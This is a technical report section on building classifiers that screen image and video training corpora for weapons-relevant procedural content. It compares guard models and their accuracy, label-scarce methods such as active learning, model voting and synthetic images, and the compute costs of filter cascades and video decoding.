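Here ℓ is the model's error on a clip, and the gradient ∇ℓ describes how that error changes with the model's parameters. If the result is positive, a training step that reduces the error on one clip should also reduce it on the other. The team kept a training clip if its average influence was positive on validation clips in the same category and not negative over the whole validation set. This left 48,337 clips, or 2.4% of the original 2 million. Training on them instead of the unfiltered public set raised accuracy from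 73.9% to 76.7%.

The main test used 535 AI-generated clips. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless clips that each model labelled as safe.

| Model | Average accuracy over seven categories | Accuracy on illegal activities | Accuracy on safe clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| SafeLens, probe only | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 23.1% | 90.8% |
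| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 52.6% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 51.3% | 88.5% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 47.5% | 47.5% | 85.3% |

SafeLens had the highest average accuracy but wrongly flagged 20.5% of the harmless clips, more than twice the rate of GPT-5.4. The probe alone wrongly flagged 12.4%. The slow stage added 3.6 points of average accuracy, but it took about 44 times as long per clip and would make a corpus filter discard more harmless video. The probe therefore seems to be the more useful part for screening a corpus.

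On the longer validation clips, with the threshold lowered to 0.6, SafeLens used about 10.5 trillion computing operations per video. That was fewer than any other model whose operations the team could count, including SafeWatch-8B and OmniGuard-7B. The team couldn't count operations for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are closed.

SafeLens's lead over the general models partly reflects its training on SafeWatch's labels. Fine-tuning the three-billion-parameter OmniGuard raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 67.7%, which suggests that learning the labelling standard helps a lot. Training on these labels doesn't explain SafeLens's lead over SafeWatch-8B, which learned from the same collection. SafeWatch's developers had reported 72.0% for SafeWatch-8B on generated clips, but they scored harmless clips within the harmful categories, whereas Nahin and colleagues scored them separately.

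SafeLens samples one frame per second, up to a limit of 20, and the test clips averaged only 6 seconds, so it typically checked about six frames of each. On an hour-long video, 20 frames would be three minutes apart. A developer could keep the rate of one per second by cutting the hour into 180 clips of 20 seconds. At the measured speed, the probe would need about 7 seconds of B200 time to check them all, or somewhat longer because each has more frames than a typical test clip. The probe's accuracy on pieces of a long demonstration is unknown.

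### GuardReasoner-Omni and what the categories cover

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a less selective approach in *GuardReasoner-Omni*. Their guard model accepts text, images, video and audio, and comes in three- and seven-billion-parameter versions. Training used one frame per second, up to 128 frames per video. The model has no fast stage, so it writes out its reasoning for every item. The team rewarded shorter correct answers in training, which cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177.

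The larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 score of 0.90 on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, and 0.96 on XD-Violence, but only 0.69 on FVC, a collection of genuine and misleading videos. Zhu and colleagues also compared its accuracy with published figures for SafeWatch-8B. SafeWatch was more accurate on UCF-Crime (96.4% to 89.7%) and FVC (79.8% to 57.4%), but slightly less accurate on XD-Violence. These results can't be ranked against SafeLens's because SafeLens was tested on different videos and had to choose among seven categories, while GuardReasoner-Omni only has to label each item as harmful or unharmful.

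Its training frames contained at most 50,176 pixels each, as many as a 224-by-224 image. That is CLIP's usual input size, at which ordinary print on a full page is illegible. A developer who wants to read bottle labels or slides in a video should therefore run OCR on separate, full-resolution frames.

None of these guards has a category for procedural hazards. SafeWatch and SafeLens cover sexual content, harassment, violence, misinformation, illegal or regulated activities, and hateful or extreme content. Their definition of illegal activities includes selling drugs or weapons, robbery, arson and scenes of war, but doesn't mention instructions or CBRN weapons. OmniGuard, which does well on images, uses the same kinds of material for video, and Zhu and colleagues tested it on SafeWatch's dataset and SafeSora. Chen and colleagues tested SafeWatch on firearms, which weren't among its training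 categories, and it reached 87.8% accuracy, but a firearm is a visible object rather than a procedure. A calm, silent demonstration of a weapons-relevant process could pass as safe under all of these policies.

### Must a filter follow the order of the steps?

For many procedures, a few frames in any order would probably be enough to identify the subject. For example, frames showing a kettle, a sachet of citric acid and a spoon suggest descaling. The filter only has to decide whether to remove the video, so it needs less information than someone trying to repeat the method.

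The classifier does need to assess the frames together, as with the sets of still images discussed earlier. Giving a VLM several frames at once meets this need, even if the model doesn't use their order.

Frame order matters when the same frames could show two different processes. A film of someone fitting a washer to a tap, played backwards, shows someone taking it out. Any rule based on the highest or average frame score gives both films the same result. If only one direction were hazardous, a filter using such a rule would have to remove both films or keep both.

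Zhu and colleagues argue that guards that judge frames one at a time can't detect step-by-step tutorials, because the danger comes from the sequence. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of order. They gave GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard for still images, 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and counted the video as flagged if any frame was. The larger version of GuardReasoner-VL scored 0.76 on UCF-Crime and 0.86 on XD-Violence, well below GuardReasoner-Omni. But GuardReasoner-Omni's training data included videos from both collections, so its higher scores could come from that training.

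Benchmarks of procedural understanding are closer to the problem, and the newer ones use video, unlike the test of shuffled instruction manuals described earlier. *SciVideoBench* (2025) tests whether models can answer difficult questions about videos of research-level experiments, which are much closer to what a weapons filter would encounter. Reasoning about an experiment is harder than recognising one, and a filter might not need to reason that well.

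*Benchmarking and Learning Object-Centric Procedural Understanding in Instructional Videos* (2025) tests models that watch the videos and, as a control, language models that receive only the questions. A language model may already know, for example, that flour goes into a cake before the tin goes in the oven. Unless a model clearly beats the question-only models, its high score doesn't show that it followed the footage. In a hazard filter, such background knowledge can help identify the process, but it can also lead the model to assume steps that the video never shows.

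*LabInstruct*, which currently evaluates video generation, could be used to test directly whether a guard relies on the order of frames. Of its 204 tasks, 103 have several actions and at least one step that depends on an earlier one. It excludes unsafe procedures, so a developer could choose a harmless one as the stand-in hazard, then run the guard on the original clips, on the same frames in random order, and on the clips played backwards. If recall and the false-positive rate barely changed, the guard would be making little use of order, and a cheaper model that pools the frames might do just as well.

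## How can a classifier be trained with almost no labelled examples?

A developer can probably start with a few hundred labelled images, if specialists choose them well and the classifier then helps select which images to label next. OpenAI built a filter for sexual and violent images this way. The method is poor at finding hazards that resemble none of the first examples, and images of the same technical procedure can look very different.

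### Why examples are scarce

If one image in 10,000 were hazardous, someone labelling random images would have to look at about 3 million to find 300. Volunteers in *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) took a median of 1.7 seconds per image, and at that speed the work would take about 1,400 hours. Those volunteers were judging subjects such as pie charts and stop signs. Deciding whether a diagram shows a weapons-relevant process takes longer, and few people are qualified to do it. The finished collection of hazardous images would also be dangerous.

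Text filtering had an easier start, because O'Brien and colleagues could draw their blocklist from papers that experts had already written.

Some classifiers for abuse imagery are trained directly on material that organisations such as NCMEC and the IWF have verified (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*). There is no known equivalent source of verified examples for weapons-relevant images.

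Only the hazardous examples are scarce, though. The web has plenty of harmless laboratory photographs, which a filter also needs to learn not to flag every photograph of a centrifuge.

### Letting the classifier choose what people label

In active learning, people label a few images and train a classifier on them, then use its scores to choose the next images to label. The fullest public account of a training-data filter built this way comes from OpenAI, which described in 2022 how it had cleaned the data for DALL·E 2, an image generator. It had used the same approach for GLIDE, an earlier generator:

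1. Write a specification of the images to remove.
2. Gather a few hundred positive examples (images that fit the specification) and negative ones for each category.
3. Train a classifier and improve it through active learning.
4. Run it on the whole dataset of hundreds of millions of images, at a threshold that favours recall over precision.

The third step used two techniques, the first of which reduces false alarms. OpenAI set the threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall, and people labelled images that scored above it. Most of these were harmless, so the labels gave the classifier examples of the kinds of picture it was wrongly flagging. The labellers also saw fewer disturbing images than they would have at a higher threshold.

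This technique can't find the positives that the classifier misses, because nobody looks at images below the threshold. Measured recall doesn't reveal them either, because a developer can calculate it only from positives that people have already found. Suppose all the first examples of descaling show electric kettles, and the classifier scores images of stove-top kettles below the threshold. Nobody labels those images, so measured recall stays near 100% even though the filter misses all of them.

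OpenAI used the second technique to look for such misses. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled set, and checked which positives they misclassified when they hadn't trained on them. It then searched the unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of those positives, and people labelled the results. With many GPUs, the active learning step took minutes rather than hours or days.

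A single stove-top kettle among the first examples might be enough to start this search, because versions of the classifier trained without it would probably misclassify it. The search can't start without such an example, so a developer should choose varied first examples, including photographs, drawings, slides and video frames, even if that means having fewer of each.

OpenAI checked the filter by training GLIDE with and without it. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or graphic content when users asked for such content. The filter discarded about 5% of the dataset, and most of what it discarded was acceptable. OpenAI published no error rates. The company preferred to remove too much because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

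Active learning still needs some positive examples to start with. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) warns that when a category is extremely rare, standard methods may use up the labelling budget before finding a single one. One remedy is to have annotators search for examples. For weapons-relevant images, specialists could start with manuals and papers they already know.

The size of the corpus is less of an obstacle, because the classifier doesn't have to score every image. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, scored only the nearest neighbours of images that already had labels. With 500 labelled images and 100 neighbours for each, the classifier has at most 50,000 candidates to score. Each newly labelled image adds its own neighbours, so the search gradually reaches more of the corpus.

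Coleman and colleagues tested this method on 611 concepts, some as rare as one image in 50,000, across three collections, the largest with 10 billion images. The method found nearly as many positives as scoring every image, with as little as a thousandth of the computation. One machine could run several rounds over the 10 billion images in seconds, once their embeddings had been computed and indexed. However, even a full search can miss unfamiliar kinds of positives, so nearly matching it doesn't mean finding them all.

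### Training a small classifier on stored embeddings

A few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a head, a small classifier that takes an existing model's embeddings as input, though they are too few to train a large image model from scratch. The linear probes discussed earlier are the simplest kind of head.

Stretcu and colleagues at Google built a system in which a user types phrases describing a concept and others describing things people might confuse with it. The system finds matching images among millions from LAION-400M, and the user labels 100 of them. It then trains a classifier head on CLIP-style embeddings and picks the 100 images for which its predictions are least certain for the user to label next. Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for a different concept. Within about five minutes, the classifiers did better than matching images against a phrase.

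They found that, on the harder concepts, a classifier trained on labels from the person who had defined the concept beat one trained on crowd workers' labels, even when the crowd labelled five times as many images. This is their most useful result for a hazard filter, because it supports spending a small budget on specialists. The result may not fully carry over, though, because a volunteer who defines "gourmet tuna" can't be wrong about what it means, but a specialist can misjudge a diagram.

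In *Positive-First Most Ambiguous*, Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) started each image search with one positive and five negative examples, then added ten labels in each of 25 rounds. A simulated user took the labels from existing datasets, so it made no mistakes. On CIFAR100-LT, a set of small pictures in which the average category makes up 1% of the images, labelling random images found 3.6% of the positives, while labelling the images the classifier was least certain about found 61%.

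When positives are rare, most uncertain images are negatives. The team's own method therefore gives priority to uncertain images that the classifier considers more likely to be positive than not. If f(x) is the classifier's score for image x, between 0 and 1, the priority is:

priority(x) = 1 − |0.5 − f(x)| if f(x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

An image that scores 0.51 has a priority of 0.99, one that scores 0.95 has 0.55, and one that scores 0.49 has only 0.49.

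To check whether the searches found varied examples, Zaher and colleagues divided each category into up to 32 clusters of similar images and counted how many clusters had at least one image found by the search. With DINOv2 embeddings, their method reached 95% of the clusters on CIFAR100-LT and 84% on ImageNet-LT, but only 68% on a collection of plant species. With CLIP embeddings, it reached 60% on the plants. The plant categories were also rarer, which may explain part of the drop, but distinguishing laboratory procedures is more like distinguishing similar plant species than recognising everyday objects.

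On the two collections of everyday subjects, more than 80% of the images that this method showed the user were positives. OpenAI deliberately did the opposite, so that its labellers saw mostly harmless images. A developer building a weapons filter has reasons to want either approach. Showing labellers more positives improves the classifier sooner, but it also enlarges the collection of dangerous material and exposes more people to it.

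### Letting several models vote

A developer can also use VLMs to label images. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used this approach to build VisionHarm-T, a dataset of more than 500,000 images, and trained a guard model on it. They fine-tuned a SigLIP encoder on unsafe images they had collected by hand, then used it to narrow down the images in LAION-400M. Four VLMs, given the definition of a category, then classified each remaining image as belonging to it or not. The team kept only the images that all four placed in the category.

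Keeping only the images that every model flags improves precision, as long as the models make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate images are hazardous, and each model flags 90% of the hazardous images and 10% of the harmless ones. The table shows what a unanimous vote keeps if the models' errors are independent.

| Independent voters | Hazardous images kept | Harmless images kept | Precision |
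|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| 4 | 66 | 1 | 99% |

If all four models made identical mistakes, the result would match the first row. Two of the four models in SafeVision's vote were different sizes of InternVL2.5.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 VLMs from eight families behaved like only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters when answering questions about pictures. On one benchmark, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, so choosing models from different families makes their votes only somewhat more independent. Bugaud studied ordinary questions and didn't test unanimous votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models share more of their errors, so replacing the voters with better ones could make them less independent.

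A unanimous vote can mislabel both harmless and hazardous images. If every model mistakes a home-brewing kit for a hazard, the picture stays in the dataset as a hazardous example. If even one model fails to recognise an obscure hazardous process, the image is rejected, which skews the dataset towards easy examples. A developer who then used the rejected images as harmless examples would train the filter to miss the hard ones. Specialists should therefore check a sample of the images on which the models disagree, as well as some that they all reject.

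A model's labels also depend on how the question is asked. InternVL2.5-26B was one of the four models that had to approve every harmful image in the first version of VisionHarm-T. When Xu and colleagues later asked it to choose a category for the test images, it labelled about 65% of the harmful ones as safe. A yes-or-no question about one category may bias a model towards yes, which would make unanimous approval weaker evidence of harm than it appears.

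The team repeatedly cleaned the dataset using a weighted vote among its own model and three other VLMs, gradually giving its own model more weight. This makes sense if the model is improving, but it also gives the model's mistakes more influence over its next training set. Noisy labels from AI models had already caused problems in SafeWatch.

The trained model nevertheless did well on familiar categories. SafeVision-8B was 92.0% accurate on VisionHarm-T, compared with 83.4% for GPT-4o. On two datasets from other groups, its lead was about 14 points on LlavaGuard's dataset and one point on UnsafeBench.

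Voting didn't solve the shortage of examples in rare categories. The training set has 324,322 sexual images but only 250 of self-harm. The weapons and substance abuse category has 28,162 images, but its definition mainly covers guns, knives, drugs, alcohol and tobacco. The definition also mentions images related to producing illegal substances, but the team reports no separate score for those.

For new categories, Xu and colleagues gave SafeVision a written policy and four examples in words, each describing an imagined image and the correct verdict. On eight categories, SafeVision-8B did about as well as general VLMs. The categories the team calls new include guns, cocaine and alcohol, which the model's training policy already covered. A smaller version of SafeVision kept reverting to the categories it had learned in training. With written examples, specialists would not have to collect hazardous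 pictures, but the examples, like a detailed CBRN policy, might be too sensitive to share.

### Generated pictures

Image generators can produce any number of examples, but classifiers trained on them often do poorly on real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared generators released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers used each generator to make 100,000 pictures from the names of 200 ImageNet categories, trained classifiers on the pictures, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. Classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators were generally less accurate.

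Training object detectors on some of these pictures gave a similar result. Average precision, a standard score out of 100, was 20.2 with real photographs, 11.9 with pictures from a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, and 3.1 with pictures from Qwen-Image, released in 2025.

The newer image generators follow instructions better and make more attractive pictures, but they tend to produce the same few kinds of scene when given only a category name. Detailed captions improved variety and overall structure but did little for fine texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model write those captions from real photographs, which a developer short of real examples wouldn't have.

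By contrast, classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures fairly well. A developer who tests a filter on generated hazards may therefore overestimate how well it will work on real ones.

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) concluded that generated images are less useful than real ones for training classifiers mainly because generators can't draw certain concepts. Those concepts probably include unusual technical procedures. A generator might produce a convincing laboratory with the wrong glassware or impossible connections, and a classifier trained on such images would learn the wrong details. If the generator got the details right, the developer would have created a new set of hazardous instructions.

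Real pictures are a better choice than generated ones when they exist. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with real ones retrieved from LAION-2B, the dataset Stable Diffusion was trained on. Classifiers trained on the real pictures did at least as well on every task. For a weapons filter, this suggests searching the corpus for harmless laboratory pictures and using generated ones only to fill specific gaps, such as a known object from an unusual angle.

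### Harmless stand-ins

Sometimes a developer can split a hazard into parts and safely collect examples of each. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024) proposes this for child abuse imagery. The system combines the outputs of one model that detects sexually explicit content and another that estimates age, so neither model has to be trained on abuse images.

François and colleagues point out that such systems can miss abuse images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. A classifier trained on confirmed material can pick up other signs. They don't give figures for the difference. Combining detectors also compounds their misses. If each catches 90% of what it should, their errors are independent and both must flag an image, the pair catches 81%.

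The equivalent for weapons could combine an image classifier with a text filter. The image classifier would learn to recognise technical procedures in general from harmless examples, such as titrations and tap repairs. The text filter would check whether the words in and around the image concern CBRN weapons. Both parts have usable training data, but the pair would miss a hazardous image with no informative text.

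A developer can also replace the hazard entirely with a stand-in, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered a fairly harmless area of biology. This is a safe way to develop the labelling process and compare methods, but a classifier trained on one procedure may not recognise another. To test this, a developer could choose ten harmless procedures, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating until each had been left out once. If recall dropped sharply on the procedure left out, the classifier would have learned what particular procedures look like, and training it on stand-ins would be unlikely to work for weapons.

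### What a first labelled set would need

None of these studies tested its method on weapons-relevant procedures. OpenAI's active learning is the most promising starting point, because it has already produced a filter for a real training corpus, starting from a few hundred examples. Using it to detect procedures would require a labelled set that few organisations could build.

At least two specialists should label each image independently, because one person's mistake matters more in a set of 300 images than in one of 300,000. They should see the image with the text that will accompany it in training, and they need an "unknown" option for cases like the "lab stuff" clip. Generalists can first remove clearly irrelevant images, such as holiday photographs, so that specialists spend their time on the difficult ones.

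Simple percentage agreement is misleading when hazards are rare. Suppose two specialists label 1,000 images and each marks 20 as hazardous, but only ten of those are the same images. They agree on 98% of the set, yet they agree on only ten of the 30 images that either one marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A third specialist could settle the disputed images and record why the first two disagreed. If most disputes come from a vague rule, the developer should rewrite the rule before collecting more labels. If the specialists disagree because the image doesn't show enough to decide, "unknown" is the right label.

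Access is harder to arrange. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation, such as NCMEC, could keep verified abuse images on a closed server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive scores without seeing the images. A similar server for weapons-relevant images would let companies compare filters on the same test, but it wouldn't give them images to train on.

For training, the organisation could compute the embeddings and train a head on its own machines, then release only the head. This would work with the small classifiers described above, but the head would need protection too because, like a shared hash list, it could help an attacker find hazardous images.

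Xu and colleagues plan a looser arrangement for VisionHarm, in which they control access and can revoke it after misuse. They are also considering withholding the most sensitive categories. Revoking access doesn't delete copies already downloaded, so a closed server is safer for weapons-relevant images.

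## What does it cost to screen billions of images and millions of hours of video?

Running a small guard model on a billion images costs about $31,000 in rented chip time. Running it on a million hours of video, sampled at one frame per second, costs about $112,000. A company that trains large models can easily afford either. Bigger guard models cost more, but a cascade can limit their use to a small part of the corpus. Decoding video can take longer than running the classifier, and having specialists check flagged content can cost more than the chip time.

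### Computing operations per item

A neural network performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. The work for one item is therefore roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

O'Brien and colleagues used this rule to estimate the cost of their text filter. It also works for images, because image models divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder has about 304 million parameters. It divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and adds one token to represent the whole image, so computing an embedding takes 2 × 304 million × 257 operations, or about 0.16 trillion. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which add only about 4% here.

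| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 embeds an image | 304 million | 257 | 0.16 trillion |
| ModernBERT-Large scores a document | 395 million | 1,000 | 0.8 trillion |
| A small guard checks an image against a policy | 0.5 billion | 2,500 | 2.5 trillion |
| A larger VLM does the same | 7 billion | 2,500 | 35 trillion |

The 2,500 tokens are an assumption, with about 700 for the image and 1,800 for a policy two or three pages long.

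Embedding an image takes about a fifth as many operations as classifying a 1,000-token document, so images don't inherently take more compute to filter than text. But a blocklist can first clear about 90% of text documents with almost no compute. If ModernBERT scores only the 8.42% that remain, the average across the whole corpus falls to 0.07 trillion operations per document.

In practice, O'Brien and colleagues saved less than that, because longer documents are more likely to contain two blocklisted terms. Their totals imply that ModernBERT used about 2 trillion operations on each document the blocklist caught. That averages 0.17 trillion operations across all the documents, almost the same number as embedding one image takes.

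Images have no equivalent of the blocklist, because a program can search captions for technical terms but can't search pixels that way. The embedding usually takes less compute to produce than any other useful information about what a picture shows. The lack of a blocklist matters most at the next stage, where ModernBERT can finish screening a text document in 0.8 trillion operations, but a 7B VLM needs over 40 times as many for an image.

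A developer can reduce that number by putting the policy first in the prompt. The policy is the same for every image, so the program can process it once and reuse the result. Only the image's 700 tokens then need new computation, about 10 trillion operations. A guard trained with the image first might need retraining before this worked well.

Operation counts can also understate running time, because chips rarely run at full speed, so measured speeds are a better basis for a budget. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the small guard's 2.5 trillion operations should take 0.008 seconds. Helff and colleagues measured 0.075 seconds for LlavaGuard's 0.5B version, over nine times as long. Writing out an answer one token at a time uses a chip inefficiently, which may explain part of the difference.

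### Budgets for a whole corpus

The 0.5B model takes 0.075 seconds per image, or about 21,000 A100-hours for a billion images. Helff and colleagues describe it as "347% faster" than the 7B model, which could mean 3.47 or 4.47 times as fast. The 7B model therefore takes either 0.26 seconds per image (72,000 A100-hours per billion) or 0.34 seconds (93,000 A100-hours per billion).

A million hours of video at one frame per second is 3.6 billion frames, or 75,000 A100-hours with the small model.

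Akash, a marketplace for rented chips, gives average prices on its service of $1.49 per A100-hour and $2.73 per H100-hour, as of 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that buyers were paying $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October, close to Akash's price. The median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses Akash's A100 price.

| Job | A100-hours | Cost |
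|---|---|---|
| Embed a billion images with CLIP | 475 | $700 |
| Run the 0.5B guard on a billion images | 21,000 | $31,000 |
| Run the 7B guard on a billion images | 72,000 or 93,000 | $108,000 or $139,000 |
| Embed a million hours of video with CLIP | 1,700 | $2,500 |
| Run the 0.5B guard on a million hours | 75,000 | $112,000 |
| Run the 7B guard on a million hours | 260,000 or 335,000 | $388,000 or $500,000 |

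The CLIP rows are estimates that assume the chip runs at 30% of its peak speed. None of the rows includes downloading or decoding.

This screening takes little compute compared with training a large model. Meta used about 30.8 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a text model it released in 2024. An H100 has roughly three times the peak speed of an A100, so running the 0.5B guard on a million hours of video would take the equivalent of about 24,000 H100-hours, or less than 0.1% of that training run. The 7B guard would take about 0.3%.

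For a small laboratory, though, running the 7B guard on a million hours of video would be a major expense. It would use most or all of the $476,000 compute contract that O'Brien and colleagues had for all their pretraining runs.

Some companies that train video models have far more than a million hours of footage. NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours for its Cosmos models, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*. The 0.5B guard would need 1.5 million A100-hours to check one frame per second of that footage, which would cost about $2.2 million. *Seaweed-7B* (2025), a paper on ByteDance's video generator, reports a pipeline that processes more than 500,000 hours of video a day. To keep up, the guard would need about 1,560 A100s running around the clock, and CLIP would need about 36.

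Checking fewer frames with a better model may cost less than using the small guard. NVIDIA's 13-billion-parameter captioning model takes eight frames from each clip and processes 1.96 clips per second on one H100. If every clip lasted a minute, it could describe a million hours of video in 8,500 H100-hours, for about $23,000. That is a fifth of the small guard's cost, even though the model is 26 times as large. However, it would miss many short steps because it takes 8 frames per minute instead of 60, and its speed relies partly on software that NVIDIA had heavily optimised.

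Real clips are often much shorter than a minute, which raises the price. The dataset released with *VidaForge* (2026), an open system for preparing video training data, has 3.14 million clips totalling 6,475 hours, an average of 7.4 seconds each. At that length, a million hours would contain 485 million clips, and captioning them with NVIDIA's model would take about 69,000 H100-hours, or $188,000. A probe that generates no text is much faster. At the speed measured for SafeLens, checking a million hours of video split into 20-second clips would take about 2,000 B200-hours.

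### How a cascade changes the cost

In a cascade with three stages, let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the cost of running each stage on one item. The first stage passes a share p₁ of all items to the second, which passes a share p₂ of those to the third. The average cost per item in the corpus is:

C = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

The filter removes a hazardous item only if the first two stages pass it on and the third flags it. Overall recall is therefore the product of the stages' recalls:

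R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Here r₂ and r₃ are the second and third stages' recall on the hazardous items that reach each stage. Testing the stages separately and multiplying their recalls can give the wrong combined recall, because multiplying assumes that the stages miss items independently. If two stages each catch 90% of hazardous images but miss exactly the same ones, their combined recall is 90%, while multiplying gives 81%.

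Suppose a developer screens a billion images with a small classifier on CLIP embeddings, then a 0.5B guard, then a large VLM that processes only 1% of the corpus. The guard's speed comes from the measurement above. The large VLM's speed of 3 seconds per image, the share of images passed to each later stage, and the recall figures are made up for this example.

| Stage | Images checked | A100-seconds per image | A100-hours | Share passed on | Recall |
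|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and classifier | 1 billion | 0.0017 | 475 | 10% | 95% |
| Small guard | 100 million | 0.075 | 2,083 | 10% | 90% |
| Large VLM | 10 million | 3 | 8,333 | Flags the hazards | 95% |
| Whole cascade | 1 billion | 0.039 on average | 10,900 | | 81% |

The cascade costs about $16,000. Running the large VLM on every image would cost $1.24 million, so the cascade saves almost 99%, but its recall is 14 percentage points lower. The large VLM accounts for three-quarters of the cascade's cost, even though it processes only one image in 100.

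The developer can recover some of the lost recall cheaply by lowering the first threshold. Suppose the classifier then sends 30% of the images to the guard, including 99% of the hazardous ones. If the guard still passes on 10% of what it receives, the total cost rises by $31,000 to about $47,000, and overall recall rises to 85%. If one image in 10,000 were hazardous, the change would catch about 3,400 more hazardous images, at roughly $9 each. The real cost would probably be lower, since the extra images look less suspicious and the guard would pass on fewer of them.

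Overall recall can't exceed the first stage's recall, however good the later stages are. If the embedding classifier misses half of the hazardous images, even a perfect VLM can catch only the other half. The same limit applies to every stage, but the first is usually the weakest because it has to be cheap. It also can't settle cases like the centrifuge photograph, so it should look for technical images in general. If 30% of a corpus were technical, the developer would have to pay to run the second stage on that 30%.

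A second route can recover some images that the first stage misses. For example, the developer could send every image that contains text through OCR and a text filter, whatever its embedding score. If either route can remove an image and their misses are independent, the combined recall is:

R = 1 − (1 − Rₐ)(1 − R_b)

If the cascade has 81% recall, the text route has 60%, and their misses are independent, their combined recall is 92%. At PP-OCRv6's measured speed, reading the text in 100 million images would add about 8,100 A100-hours, or $12,000.

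### Cascades in use

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage cascade that TikTok runs on new videos. The first stage compares each video's embedding with a bank of "seed" videos that represent high-risk content. Only videos similar to a seed go to the second stage, a fine-tuned VLM based on a seven-billion-parameter language model. Like ShieldGemma 2, the VLM gives a score based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which is faster than writing out an explanation.

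The first stage removed 97.5% of the traffic, and Wang and colleagues report that the cascade cost 1.5% as much as running the VLM on everything. The cost formula would give at least 2.5% if all videos took the same work, so the two figures probably come from different measurements, but the saving is clearly large. In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos and its precision improved by 19%.

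The team tested the VLM on 50,000 videos that the first stage had already passed to it, so its scores don't reflect any violations the first stage missed, which the team acknowledges can happen. A weapons filter with the same design would also need hazardous seed videos.

Fine-tuning the VLM took about 20 hours on eight A100s, which would cost about $240 at Akash's price. The 100,000 labelled videos used for training probably cost much more.

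*COEF-VQ* (2024) describes another cascade for short videos. On one task, the cascade performed nearly as well as the VLM alone while sending the VLM 16.7% of the queries. That is almost seven times the share in TikTok's system, so a developer can't assume that a cheap first stage will clear 97% of a corpus. The share it clears depends on the subject and on how many misses the developer will accept.

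A more capable model also isn't always a better filter. *Data Filtering Networks*, by Fang, Jose and colleagues, tested filters that select useful image-text pairs for training CLIP models. A filter with high ImageNet accuracy could produce worse training data than a low-accuracy filter trained on a small amount of high-quality data. These filters selected for usefulness, not hazards, but the result is a reason to test a cheap filter before paying for a large one.

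### Decoding video

Operation counts leave out the time chips spend waiting for data. The wait can be long for video because a program has to decode the file before a model can process any frames.

Video files store complete pictures, called keyframes, only at intervals. Most other frames contain only the changes from nearby frames. To recover a frame between two keyframes, the decoder usually has to start at the earlier keyframe and work forward, so taking a tenth as many frames doesn't reduce the decoding to a tenth.

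*Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) found that decoding long clips took more time than the VLM's own computation. Requesting smaller frames didn't avoid the main work, because the decoder still had to reconstruct each frame before shrinking it. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes preparing data for a video model, also identifies decoding as the main bottleneck.

The evidence on which hardware decodes video fastest is mixed. AI chips often have separate circuits for decoding, and *Summer-22B* got the highest speed from software that uses them. *Training Video Foundation Models with NVIDIA NeMo* (2025) reports that hardware decoding and encoding made those stages three times as fast. In *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency*, however, decoding on the GPU took 1.7 times as long as on ordinary processors when the program needed 16 frames per clip, and 2.3 times as long with 64.

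The way the programs read the files probably explains the difference in speed. *Summer-22B* decodes video in continuous chunks, while the slower tests jumped between scattered frames, and each jump stalled the hardware decoder. A filter that samples every second could therefore decode whole videos in order on a GPU. A filter that needs only a few frames per video may do better with ordinary processors, which are also cheaper to rent. It could save more by using only keyframes, although their spacing varies from file to file.

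The most expensive AI chips aren't necessarily the best at handling video. NVIDIA re-encoded all the clips for Cosmos into one format and tested several ways of doing it. An H100, which has no encoding circuits, processed 0.0574 videos per second with 28 CPU cores. An L40S, a cheaper chip that has them, reached 0.3702 after NVIDIA changed the software and processed clips in batches. At those speeds, a million videos would take 4,800 H100-hours or 750 L40S-hours. A filter only has to decode the videos, so it should cost less.

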